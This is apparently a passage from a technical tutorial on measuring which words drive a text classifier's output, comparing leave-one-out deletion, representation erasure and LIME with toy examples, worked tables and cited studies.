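# Measuring Which Words Drive a Text Classifier: Leave-One-Out Deletion, Representation Erasure and LIME

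## What a word-importance score measures

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or genuine for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a person can't tell why a text got its label by reading the millions of numbers inside one. Word-importance scores are meant to explain part of this. Each score estimates how much one word in the text raised or lowered the classifier's output for a chosen label.

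Three methods compute such scores by removing something and measuring how the output changes. Leave-one-out deletion removes one word at a time, runs the classifier on the rest of the text, and takes the fall in the output as that word's score. Representation erasure, which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) proposed in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, sets part of a network's vectors (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside it) to zero and measures the change. The part can be a single vector dimension, a unit in a middle layer or a whole word, and erasing a whole word is nearly the same as leave-one-out deletion. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many random sets of words from the text. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs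 on the shortened texts and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

All three are post-hoc methods, meaning that they are applied to a finished classifier and don't change it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, contrast them with intrinsic methods, which need a model designed to be interpretable. A post-hoc method cannot hurt the classifier's accuracy, and an investigator can apply it after something has gone wrong. But it may give a false explanation of a model not designed to be explained, a long-standing concern that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar take seriously.

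*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME, in terms of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the results as one number per part. Two methods that make different choices can therefore give the same word different scores, even when both are implemented correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that a ranking means little to a reader who doesn't know what they are. The choice of behaviour to track is easy to overlook because "the output" of a classifier can mean several things.

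### Words, tokens and labels

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) defines a document $d$ as a sequence of words $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ and a classifier as a function that assigns each label $c$ a probability $\hat f(d, c)$. The probabilities for one document add up to 1, and the predicted label is the one with the highest probability. This notation distinguishes words by position, so two occurrences of "good" are separate inputs, although LIME's usual set-up for text only records whether a word is present or absent.

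A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a network processes it. The vocabulary contains common words whole but rarer ones only in pieces, called subword tokens. *Inseq* (2023) gives the example of "Explanation", which might become "Expl" and "anation", and describes a software toolkit that merges the scores of such pieces into one score per word. In *DePass* (2025), a paper on another scoring method, "Catalonia" becomes "Catal" and "onia", and the word's score can spread over both.

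Deleting only the piece "onia" would leave a fragment that rarely appears in ordinary writing, which is one reason to remove and score whole words. Delaunay (2026) also had a more practical reason for scoring whole words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* audits seven recent classifiers that use three incompatible vocabularies, so the pieces in one model had no counterpart in another. The tokenizers also tended to split the terms a doctor would care about, such as the blood pressure reading "68/40".

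### Probability, log-odds and log-likelihood

The obvious quantity to track is the probability $p$ of the chosen label, but its log-odds and log-likelihood are also common. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 0 at $p = 0.5$ and grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. With more than two labels, the log-odds can compare the chosen label with all the others combined. The log-likelihood, $\ln p$, is 0 at $p = 1$ and falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

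The difference between log-odds and probability matters most when a classifier is very confident. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from +4.5 to +2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows apply the same 1.7 drop in log-odds from different starting points.

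| Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds | Fall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 to 0.943 | 0.046 | 1.69 | 0.048 |
| 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.057 to 0.011 | 0.046 | 1.69 | 1.65 |

Log-likelihood behaves much like probability when the probability is near 1 and much like log-odds when it is near 0. A 0.05 change in probability could reflect a trivial word or an important one, depending on the classifier's initial probability.

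For leave-one-out deletion on a single text, the choice among these three quantities changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the words. This is because every score compares the same starting output with the output after one deletion, and all three quantities rise and fall together. The ranking can change when a method combines several runs of the classifier into one score, as LIME does, or averages over many texts. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives a case, with a different scoring method, in which the order of the important features, pooled over many inputs, differs between log-odds and probability.

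### The predicted label and the correct label

Madsen and colleagues illustrate their survey with the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". A human annotator marked it negative, but the model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18, so it wrongly predicts "positive".

When the model predicts "positive" for a negative text, a word's score can explain either the predicted label or the correct one. Suppose that deleting "unfulfilling" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.18 to 0.05. The word scores +0.13 for the correct label, because it raised that label's probability, though not enough to change the prediction. It scores −0.13 for the predicted label, because it lowered the probability of "positive" by the same amount. With two labels and probability as the output, the two scores are always equal in size and opposite in sign. With three or more labels this may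 not hold, since a word can raise the probability of both the predicted and the correct label at the expense of a third.

Some papers score words against the predicted label and others against the correct one, often under the same name. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define leave-one-out importance as the change in probability of the label the model originally predicted, whether or not that label is correct. Li and colleagues instead use the log-likelihood of the correct label, which suits error analysis, part of their purpose. In the review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", whose correct label is positive, the word "skip" gets a score of −0.83, meaning that the network did better without it. If the network had classified that review as negative, "skip" would have counted as support under a score for the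 predicted label. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the choice open and explain each label separately.

Scores for the correct label also require a person to have labeled the text. When a classifier sorts texts that no one has read, only the predicted label is available.

### One text or a whole dataset

A local score measures a word's importance in one text, while a global score summarises its importance over a dataset, usually by combining local scores. Li and colleagues compute a word's global score by averaging the effect of erasing it over all the test examples that contain it.

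The method used to combine local scores affects which words rank highest. Local scores are noisy, as Mor and colleagues point out, and adding them up favours frequent words. Even "the" can collect enough small accidental scores to end up near the top. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words instead, so a word that appears only once in the dataset can rank first if it happens to score highly there. An average can also hide an important word. If "happy" pushes the classifier towards the correct label in half the reviews and away from it in the other half, its average score for the correct label may be close to zero.

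Global scores are still useful for finding patterns in a classifier's behavior that no single text would reveal. Mor and colleagues examined a classifier that separates spam from genuine Amazon reviews of toys and games, and found that "Christmas" was among the words that most increased its tendency to label a review as spam. But Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter globally but not in a particular text, or the other way round.

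### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The weight on "Posting" comes from the training data, where the word appeared in 22% of messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

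No person asked to underline the important words in that message would pick "Posting", so the explanation has low plausibility. Plausibility is how well the scores match what people consider important or convincing. Faithfulness is how well they reflect what the classifier actually computes. The explanation seems to be faithful, and it is valuable because it looks wrong. An explanation that highlighted "church" and "belief" would have been more plausible and, for this classifier, probably less faithful.

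*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) offers a cleaner case because its classifier is a logistic regression, whose word weights can be read directly. Trained on film reviews, the classifier gave "spielberg" a strong positive weight, and its weight on "seagal" (the martial-arts actor) was larger in magnitude than its weight on "failure". A faithful method has to report the influence of these names, even if it seems unreasonable, because the scores describe the classifier and not the quality of the films.

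An odd word near the top of a ranking does not show that the ranking reflects the classifier accurately. Delaunay scored a hospital note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, which a classifier had rated as needing immediate care with probability 0.987. Leave-one-out deletion ranked "glasses" (the patient wears them for reading) third, ahead of "slurred" and "sudden", although removing it lowered the probability by only 0.005. For the same note and classifier, LIME ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest. Delaunay's explanation is that several stroke symptoms were each enough to keep the probability high, so removing any one of them barely changed it. A reader who saw only the rankings containing "posting" and "glasses" could not tell that a classifier really did rely on "posting", while the score for "glasses" seems to be an artefact of the scoring method.

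In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also reject comparison with human-provided labels, which rewards an explanation for matching what the model *should* do and so brings the test closer to measuring plausibility. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the classifier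 works. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers test an explanation's faithfulness with proxies, and the result can depend on the proxy, the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

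Scoring individual words loses some information about how a classifier decides. *UNMASK* (2026) reports removal tests on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Those built on the networks BERT and RoBERTa relied on how many words the two sentences shared, and removing that overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points. Because this cue is a relation between the two sentences, a list of word scores can at best show it indirectly.

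### Two toy classifiers

Real classifiers are too large to list all their outputs. The two invented classifiers below are small enough to write out in full, so we know what each one computes before scoring any words. If two methods give different word scores for the same classifier, the difference can only come from how they divide credit among the words.

Toy A reads the text "superb wonderful film". It gives a probability of 0.9 for "positive" if "superb" or "wonderful" is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

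| Words left in the text | P(positive) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| superb wonderful film | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| superb wonderful | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| superb film | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| wonderful film | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| superb | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| wonderful | 0.9 | +2.20 |
| film | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| (empty text) | 0.1 | −2.20 |

Toy B reads "not bad".

| Words left in the text | P(positive) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
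| not bad | 0.8 | +1.39 |
| not | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| bad | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0 |

In Toy A, either word of praise is enough by itself, much as any one of the stroke symptoms would be in Delaunay's hospital note. In Toy B, each word alone lowers the output below 0.5, the output for an empty text, but the two together raise it to 0.8.

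## Leave-one-out deletion

For a text of $n$ words, leave-one-out deletion (LOO) works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the complete text and record its output for the chosen label.
2. Delete one word, run the classifier on the rest, and subtract the new output from the original one. The difference is the word's score.
3. Put the word back and repeat step 2 for each of the other words.

If $x$ is the text, $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $f$ is the output, the score is

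$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

The procedure takes $n + 1$ model calls, so a twenty-word review needs 21.

LOO needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the internals are secret. Two networks that give the same outputs for the same texts also get the same scores, even if their internals differ. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites this property and faithfulness as reasons to use LOO as the reference standard for faster methods. LOO's scores for the two toy classifiers below give reason for caution about relying on it this much.

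### Earlier versions

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a close precursor of LOO in 2008, for any kind of classifier. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes the method as comparing the original prediction with the average prediction after changing one input value. The method averages over other values because many classifiers need a value for every input. For example, a model that predicts survival on the Titanic from sex, age and ticket class can't easily run without an age. LOO can delete a word without replacing it because a text classifier can run on the shorter text.

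Images have the same problem as tables, since cutting out a patch leaves a hole. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class, to find out whether the network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

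Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, brought the idea to sentences, but they tracked the network's internal vector for the sentence instead of a label's probability. Their omission score is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h(S),\, h(S_{-i})\big),$$

where $h(S)$ is the vector for sentence $S$ and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They applied it to a network with two branches, one trained to predict the picture that a caption describes and the other to predict the next word. The picture branch reacted mostly to missing nouns, while the next-word branch reacted to most kinds of word and was relatively more sensitive to prepositions and determiners such as "the". So the same word in the same caption can matter a lot for one task and little for another. The omission score has no sign,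 though, and isn't tied to any label. It measures how far the vector moved and leaves open whether the move favoured "positive" or "negative".

In the same year Li and colleagues went back to measuring a word's effect on the label, dividing each change in log-likelihood by the original log-likelihood. The division matters when they average a word's scores over many texts, but it doesn't affect the ranking within one text, because every word's score there has the same divisor. If removing a word lowers the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.35, the relative change is about 100, but a fall from 0.60 to 0.10 gives only about 3.5. Texts whose original probability was close to 1 can therefore dominate the average.

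### Choices that change the scores

The formula doesn't define "without word $i$". The removal rule determines what replaces the missing word, and it affects both the network's input and the positions of the remaining words.

| Removal rule | What the classifier receives | Positions of later words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | Each moves up by one |
| Unknown or mask token | A placeholder where the word was | Unchanged |
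| Padding token | The filler that normally lengthens short texts | Unchanged |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros where the word's vector was | Unchanged |
| Attention mask | The complete text, with the word blocked from influencing the others | Unchanged |
| Substitute word | A different word, often one that a language model suggests | Usually unchanged |

The names of these rules can be misleading. For example, the "zero" version of LOO in the *Double Trouble* experiments (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) inserts a padding token.

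The attention mask applies to transformers, the type of network behind most current text classifiers. A transformer updates each word's vector by mixing in information from other words, a step called attention, and the mask gives the removed word zero weight in this step. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that masking a token in every layer gives the same result as deleting it while holding the other tokens' positions fixed. This is because attention is the only step in which one token affects another, so a token with zero weight there has no effect on the rest. Any difference between deletion scores and full attention-mask scores therefore comes from the shift in positions that deletion causes.

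How much the rule matters depends on how many words are missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random tokens, between 20% and 80% of each text, under five different rules and compared the classifiers' accuracy. For a film-review classifier built on the network BERT, accuracy fell by up to 10.45 percentage points more with zero vectors than with mask tokens. When Pham and colleagues deleted a single token, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on passages of about 300 tokens. The rule probably matters less for LOO than for methods that remove many words at once, although an average over a dataset can hide large effects on particular words.

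Probability and log-odds give the same ranking on a single text, but the choice between them could matter to anyone who uses the sizes of the scores. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict LOO scores for passages of a document, first as falls in log-odds and then as falls in probability. The model's top-ranked passage matched evidence marked by people 63.1% of the time in both cases, averaged over eight classifiers.

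Leave-one-out scores for subword tokens don't add up to the score for the whole word. If the network can recognise "Catalonia" from "Catal" alone, and nearly can from "onia" alone, then deleting either piece may change the output little, while deleting both changes it a lot. Scoring the whole word requires deleting all its pieces in the same run.

Repeated words cause the same problem. When "terrible" appears twice in a review, deleting one copy leaves the other, so both may score near zero. Deleting every copy together gives one score for the word. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the effect of repetition in long visual documents, where a fact may appear in a paragraph and again in a chart. For 41–56% of the items tested, masking one region made it seem unnecessary, even though removing every instance of the fact changed the answer. Regions of a document are much larger than words,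 so these percentages may not apply to reviews or emails.

An investigator can also delete phrases, sentences or longer passages. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines its units as any contiguous chunk of text, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Larger units need fewer runs and keep words that work together in the same unit, but they don't show which word inside the unit mattered. Scoring every possible phrase would avoid choosing a unit size but would take many more runs, because a twenty-word text contains 210 contiguous phrases, counting single words and the whole text.

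### Scores for the two toys

Toy A gives "superb wonderful film" a probability of 0.9 for "positive". Deleting any one of the three words leaves the probability at 0.9, because either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough to produce it. All three words therefore get a score of 0, so LOO can't distinguish "superb" and "wonderful", which produce the prediction, from "film", which has no effect.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the same example in its simplest form, the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so anyone testing the values one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with the answer.

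Toy B gives "not bad" a probability of 0.8. Deleting "not" leaves "bad", which gets 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting "bad" leaves "not", which gets 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4. The two scores sum to 1.1, but the complete text is only 0.3 above the 0.5 that the classifier gives an empty text, so the scores can't be shares of that 0.3. The same problem remains in log-odds, where the scores are 3.58 and 1.79 but the complete text is only 1.39 above the empty text.

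A formula from Štrumbelj and Kononenko shows where the extra credit comes from. It splits a prediction into contributions from single inputs and from combinations of inputs. For deletions, a word's own effect is the change in the prediction when the word is added to an empty text. The interaction of two words is their joint effect minus the sum of their own effects.

| | Own effect | Interaction with the other word | LOO score |
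|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A, "superb" | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Toy A, "wonderful" | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Toy B, "not" | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Toy B, "bad" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

In Toy B, deleting either word removes the whole interaction of +0.8, so LOO adds the full amount to the scores of both "not" and "bad". In Toy A, the interaction is negative because the second word of praise adds nothing once the first is there. LOO adds the full −0.8 to both words' scores, which cancels their individual effects.

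The same holds for longer texts. If $I(W)$ is the contribution of a set of words $W$, then

$$f(x) = f(\text{empty}) + \sum_{W} I(W), \qquad s_i = \sum_{W \text{ containing } i} I(W).$$

An interaction among three words contributes to the output once, but LOO counts it in the score of each of the three words. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the total change in output between an empty text and the full text only when words don't interact, so that each word has the same effect whatever the other words are.

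LOO measures whether a word is necessary given all the others, so it is useful for finding out whether one particular word could be dropped from an email without changing its label. It doesn't measure how much of the prediction each word is responsible for. A word's importance under LOO can also change when the rest of the text changes. Feng and colleagues show a question in which "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one other word.

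Štrumbelj and Kononenko address this by measuring the effect of adding a value to every subset of the others and dividing the effect of each interaction equally among the values involved. Each value in "1 OR 1" therefore gets half the credit. They estimate the result from a random sample because twenty words have more than a million subsets.

Real classifiers show the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues tested LOO on classifiers made from language models, using sentences and table rows as the units. On four models trained specifically for classification, LOO's top-ranked unit matched evidence marked by people for 75–80% of questions. Their own method, which learns to predict LOO scores from the network's attention weights, did so for 85–90%. The two methods performed about equally well on questions where removing a single unit could change the prediction significantly. LOO did worse on other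 questions, including those where the document repeated the evidence and those where the classifier could answer without the document. In the second case, though, a low LOO score may correctly reflect that the classifier didn't need the unit.

### The gradient shortcut

Neural networks allow a cheaper estimate of LOO. A network represents each word as a vector called its embedding, $e_i$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, which give the rate at which the output changes as that number changes slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the words with one run forwards through the network and one pass backwards, however long the text is. The shortcut multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

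$$s_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} f(x) \cdot e_i.$$

This shortcut treats the output as linear near the actual text. Replacing the word's embedding $e_i$ with zeros changes it by $-e_i$, so the predicted drop in output is the gradient times $e_i$. The shortcut therefore approximates LOO with a zero vector in place of the word, and any difference between that and real deletion adds to its error. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the method gradient × input and credits it to Denil and colleagues (2015).

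Papers condense the products into one number in different ways. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses either their mean or their $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. The mean is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions in the embedding, so it ranks words in the same order as the dot product. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports a label from one that counts against it, and it doesn't estimate the LOO score.

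Gradient × input fails to approximate the effect of deleting a word when the output changes nonlinearly between the word's presence and its absence. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that the effect of setting one input to zero equals a first-order (linear) term plus higher-order terms in that same input. Gradient × input includes only the first-order term.

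The shortcut most clearly underestimates the fall in probability when the classifier is confident. In Delaunay's example, removing a cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 and the probability by 0.046. Suppose the log-odds fall in a straight line as the cue's embedding shrinks to zero. The shortcut then gives the exact change in log-odds, but it estimates a fall in probability of only 0.018 because the probability curve is almost flat near 1. If removing the cue lowered the log-odds to −1.5 instead, the probability would fall by 0.81, but the shortcut would give 0.07.

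The shortcut can also get the ranking wrong. Let $t$ run from 0, when a word is absent, to 1, when it is fully present. Suppose one word adds $3\tanh(3t)$ to the log-odds, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, and another adds $t$. LOO gives the words scores of 2.99 and 1, but the shortcut gives them 0.09 and 1 because it uses only the slope at $t = 1$, where the first word's curve is nearly flat.

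Interactions between words don't cause this kind of error, and the shortcut handles them no better than LOO does. For example, Toy B extends to partly present words as $0.5 - 0.1a - 0.4b + 0.8ab$, where $a$ is the presence of "not" and $b$ the presence of "bad". Its slopes at the complete text are 0.7 and 0.4, equal to the LOO scores. The same extension of Toy A gives slopes of 0, 0 and 0.

Feng and colleagues used the shortcut throughout their experiments on repeatedly removing the least important word, and report that it selected the same words as an exhaustive search. This is encouraging, but it concerns only the least important words, while most readers of an explanation look at the most important ones.

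Liaw and colleagues estimate some of the missing higher-order terms. They give each token a weight that gradually masks it from attention, compute the first-order term exactly for all tokens together, and estimate the later terms from random combinations of weights. If those terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the accuracy required rather than the length of the text. Their experiment is small, with twelve passages and a language model of about a billion parameters. They note that deleting each of the twelve passages in turn may be quicker for a text of that size.

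## Erasing vector dimensions, hidden units and words

Unlike leave-one-out deletion, which needs only a classifier's outputs, representation erasure usually requires access to the network itself. This is because the investigator sets part of a vector to zero partway through the computation and then runs the later layers on the result. Li and colleagues applied one formula to the dimensions of word vectors, to units in hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) and to whole words. Erasing dimensions and units is meant to show how a network stores information, which can't be learned from a list of word scores.

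Removing units to see what they do goes back at least to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error on the training data without the unit minus its error with it. They used the scores to understand small networks and to remove units a network didn't need.

### The importance formula

For an example $e$ with correct label $c$, let $P(c \mid e)$ be the probability that the network gives to that label. The loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so it grows as the probability falls:

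$$\ell(e) = -\ln P(c \mid e).$$

Let $\ell_d(e)$ be the loss after part $d$ has become zero. Li and colleagues define the importance of $d$ as an average over a set of examples $E$:

$$I(d) = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E} \; \frac{\ell(e) - \ell_d(e)}{\ell(e)}.$$

The sign in this formula is the wrong way round for the paper's own tables. Erasing a useful part raises the loss, which makes the numerator negative, yet the tables give important words positive scores, such as 9.529 for "wonderful". The printed formula could never produce that number, because a loss is never below zero and so the fraction can't exceed 1. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review of explanation methods, reprints the formula with the same sign. The scores below follow the tables and use

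$$\frac{\ell_d(e) - \ell(e)}{\ell(e)},$$

the relative increase in loss. A score of 5 means that the loss grew to six times its original size. These scores have no upper limit but can't fall below −1, so in an average one example scoring +5.4 outweighs five examples scoring −0.9.

A network with two hidden units shows what dividing by the loss does. Suppose a text's hidden vector is (1, 2), and the output layer multiplies it by the weights (2, 0.5) and adds the products to get the log-odds of the correct label. Unit 1 contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and unit 2 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, for log-odds of 3 and a probability of 0.953. The second half of the table repeats the calculation with a bias of −3, a constant that the output layer adds to the log-odds for every text.

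| Bias | Unit set to zero | P(correct label) | Loss | Relative increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.953 | 0.049 | |
| 0 | Unit 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 5.4 |
| 0 | Unit 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 1.6 |
| −3 | None | 0.500 | 0.693 | |
| −3 | Unit 1 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 2.1 |
| −3 | Unit 2 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.9 |

Unit 1 adds 2 to the log-odds in both cases, but its score falls from 5.4 to 2.1 because the network with the bias gives the label a lower probability before erasure. The drop in probability from erasing the unit changes in the opposite direction, from 0.22 to 0.38. If the network gets the example badly wrong, with starting log-odds of −5, the same contribution gives a score of only 0.4. As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, the score rises towards $e^2 - 1$, or about 6.4, so examples the network classifies correctly with high confidence can dominate an average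 over a dataset.

Zero is also not a neutral value for a hidden unit. Mozer and Smolensky point out that a bias could replace a unit with nearly constant activity. If unit 2 above had the value 2 for every text, it couldn't help distinguish texts, and adding 1 to the bias would have the same effect. Zeroing it would still produce a score of 1.6. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a disabled component with the constant that least harms the network's average performance, which would give this unit a score of 0.

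### Dimensions 31 and 26

Li and colleagues first erased dimensions of word vectors in networks trained on eight word-level tasks. Three of the tasks were tagging words in sentences, for example with their part of speech. The other five were predicting a word's prefix, suffix, sentiment, length and frequency. The word vectors came from GloVe and word2vec, which compute each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text.

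With GloVe vectors, dimension 31 stood out as important across most tasks, followed by dimension 26. Both correlate with word frequency, which accounts for 55% of the variation in dimension 31 (R-squared = 0.55) and 27% in dimension 26 (R-squared = 0.27). A network could plausibly use frequency for many tasks, since the most common English words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns.

The authors then removed these dimensions from the vectors and trained new networks on the remaining ones. The table gives accuracy for three of the tasks. Its last row gives the mean squared error in predicting the logarithm of word frequency, where lower is better. The last column concerns dropout, a training technique that here sets a randomly chosen fifth of the values to zero.

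| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 | All dimensions, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.857 |
| Named entities | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Sentiment | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| Frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.861 |

Removing the two highest-scoring dimensions had almost no effect on the new networks' performance. Accuracy changed by at most 0.006 on every classification task except sentiment. The drop for sentiment was about 17 words in a test set of 446, and it disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed, so it may well be chance. The error in predicting frequency rose by only 2% without dimension 31, the dimension most closely tied to frequency. The other dimensions must have held much of the same information.

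So a high erasure score shows that one trained network would do badly if it suddenly lost a dimension, not that the task needs the dimension. A low score is just as easy to misread, and Jiang (2026) explains why in *Refit the Probe* with an example of two numbers. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and an investigator erases the first copy. Performance collapses if the later layers read the first copy, but doesn't change if they read the second. The vector still contains $y$ in both cases.

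Jiang found both patterns in networks trained to keep track of something as they read a sequence. The experiments removed the direction that a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's vectors) had learned to use. On a bracket-counting task, this lowered accuracy by close to a third, yet a newly trained probe could still read the count. In a pretrained network that tracked whether a running count was odd or even, removing the direction lowered accuracy by just 0.02%, but removing every direction a probe could use eliminated nearly all of it. This is the same kind of redundancy as in Toy A, but inside the network.

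Later work supports the link with frequency. *A Mechanism for Producing Aligned Latent Spaces with Autoencoders* (2021) examined 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 500,000 words and found that common words line up more closely with the vectors' main direction. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links unusually large dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occurred in the training text. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues zeroed a few such dimensions in the last layer of eight language models. Next-word accuracy fell by 5 to 19 percentage points in six models and by less than half a point in the other two, while erasing equally many random dimensions made almost no difference. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of common words such as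 "the". A large effect from erasing a dimension may therefore come from disrupting the network's general behavior and have little to do with the text in question.

Dropout spread importance more evenly over the GloVe dimensions, which makes sense because a network can't depend on a dimension that often vanishes during training. But it also more than doubled the error in predicting frequency (last column of the table), and it makes low scores harder to interpret. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that dropout makes networks robust to losing parts only up to the fraction dropped in training, and that beyond this point they may still rely heavily on single directions. Erasing one dimension at a time removes far less than a fifth of them, so a network trained with dropout could look as if it didn't rely on any particular dimension.

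Li and colleagues also erased hidden units, one layer at a time, and found that importance was spread more evenly across units in the higher layers. This could be because the units contribute different things or because they are redundant, and single-unit scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Words in film reviews

The experiments on erasing whole words compared three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Its labels have five grades, from strongly negative to strongly positive. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a single vector at each word. An LSTM adds gates that control what this vector keeps and discards, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions.

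| Position in the ranking | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | wonderful (9.5) | stillborn (5.9) | flawless (3.3) |
| 20th | lukewarm (6.4) | brilliant (5.4) | waste (2.3) |
| 60th | sparkles (3.5) | bravely (2.7) | mesmerizing (1.1) |

In all three lists, most of the top words express an opinion, with a few oddities such as "pet", "rent" and "screenwriters". Positive and negative words appear together because the score is computed for the correct label, whichever it is. The bidirectional LSTM has the largest scores. It may react more strongly to opinion words, or it may only be more confident, which also raises the scores, as the two-unit example showed. Comparing changes in log-odds would have been a fairer test.

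A negative score means that a word made the network do worse, and Li and colleagues used these scores to study its errors. Two of the lowest scores for the bidirectional LSTM belong to "revelatory" (−0.90), in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and "lacks" (−0.88), in a positive review that goes on to say what makes up for the lack. In both reviews, a strong word suggests the opposite of the overall sentiment, and the network seems to have given that word too much weight.

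However, a score near −1 doesn't show that the network made a mistake. If the probability of the correct label was $p$ before erasure and the word's score is $I$, the probability afterwards is $p^{1+I}$. A score of −0.90 could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.79, which probably corrects an error, or from 0.90 to 0.99, which changes nothing important.

The five grades also produce some puzzling scores. "Captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", whose correct label is positive, and its score is also negative in the other two networks. The word probably shifted the prediction from positive to strongly positive. Very short reviews produce even stranger scores. For the RNN, "hmm" scores −0.71 in the review "hmm.", where erasing it leaves only a full stop.

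### The smallest set of words that flips the label

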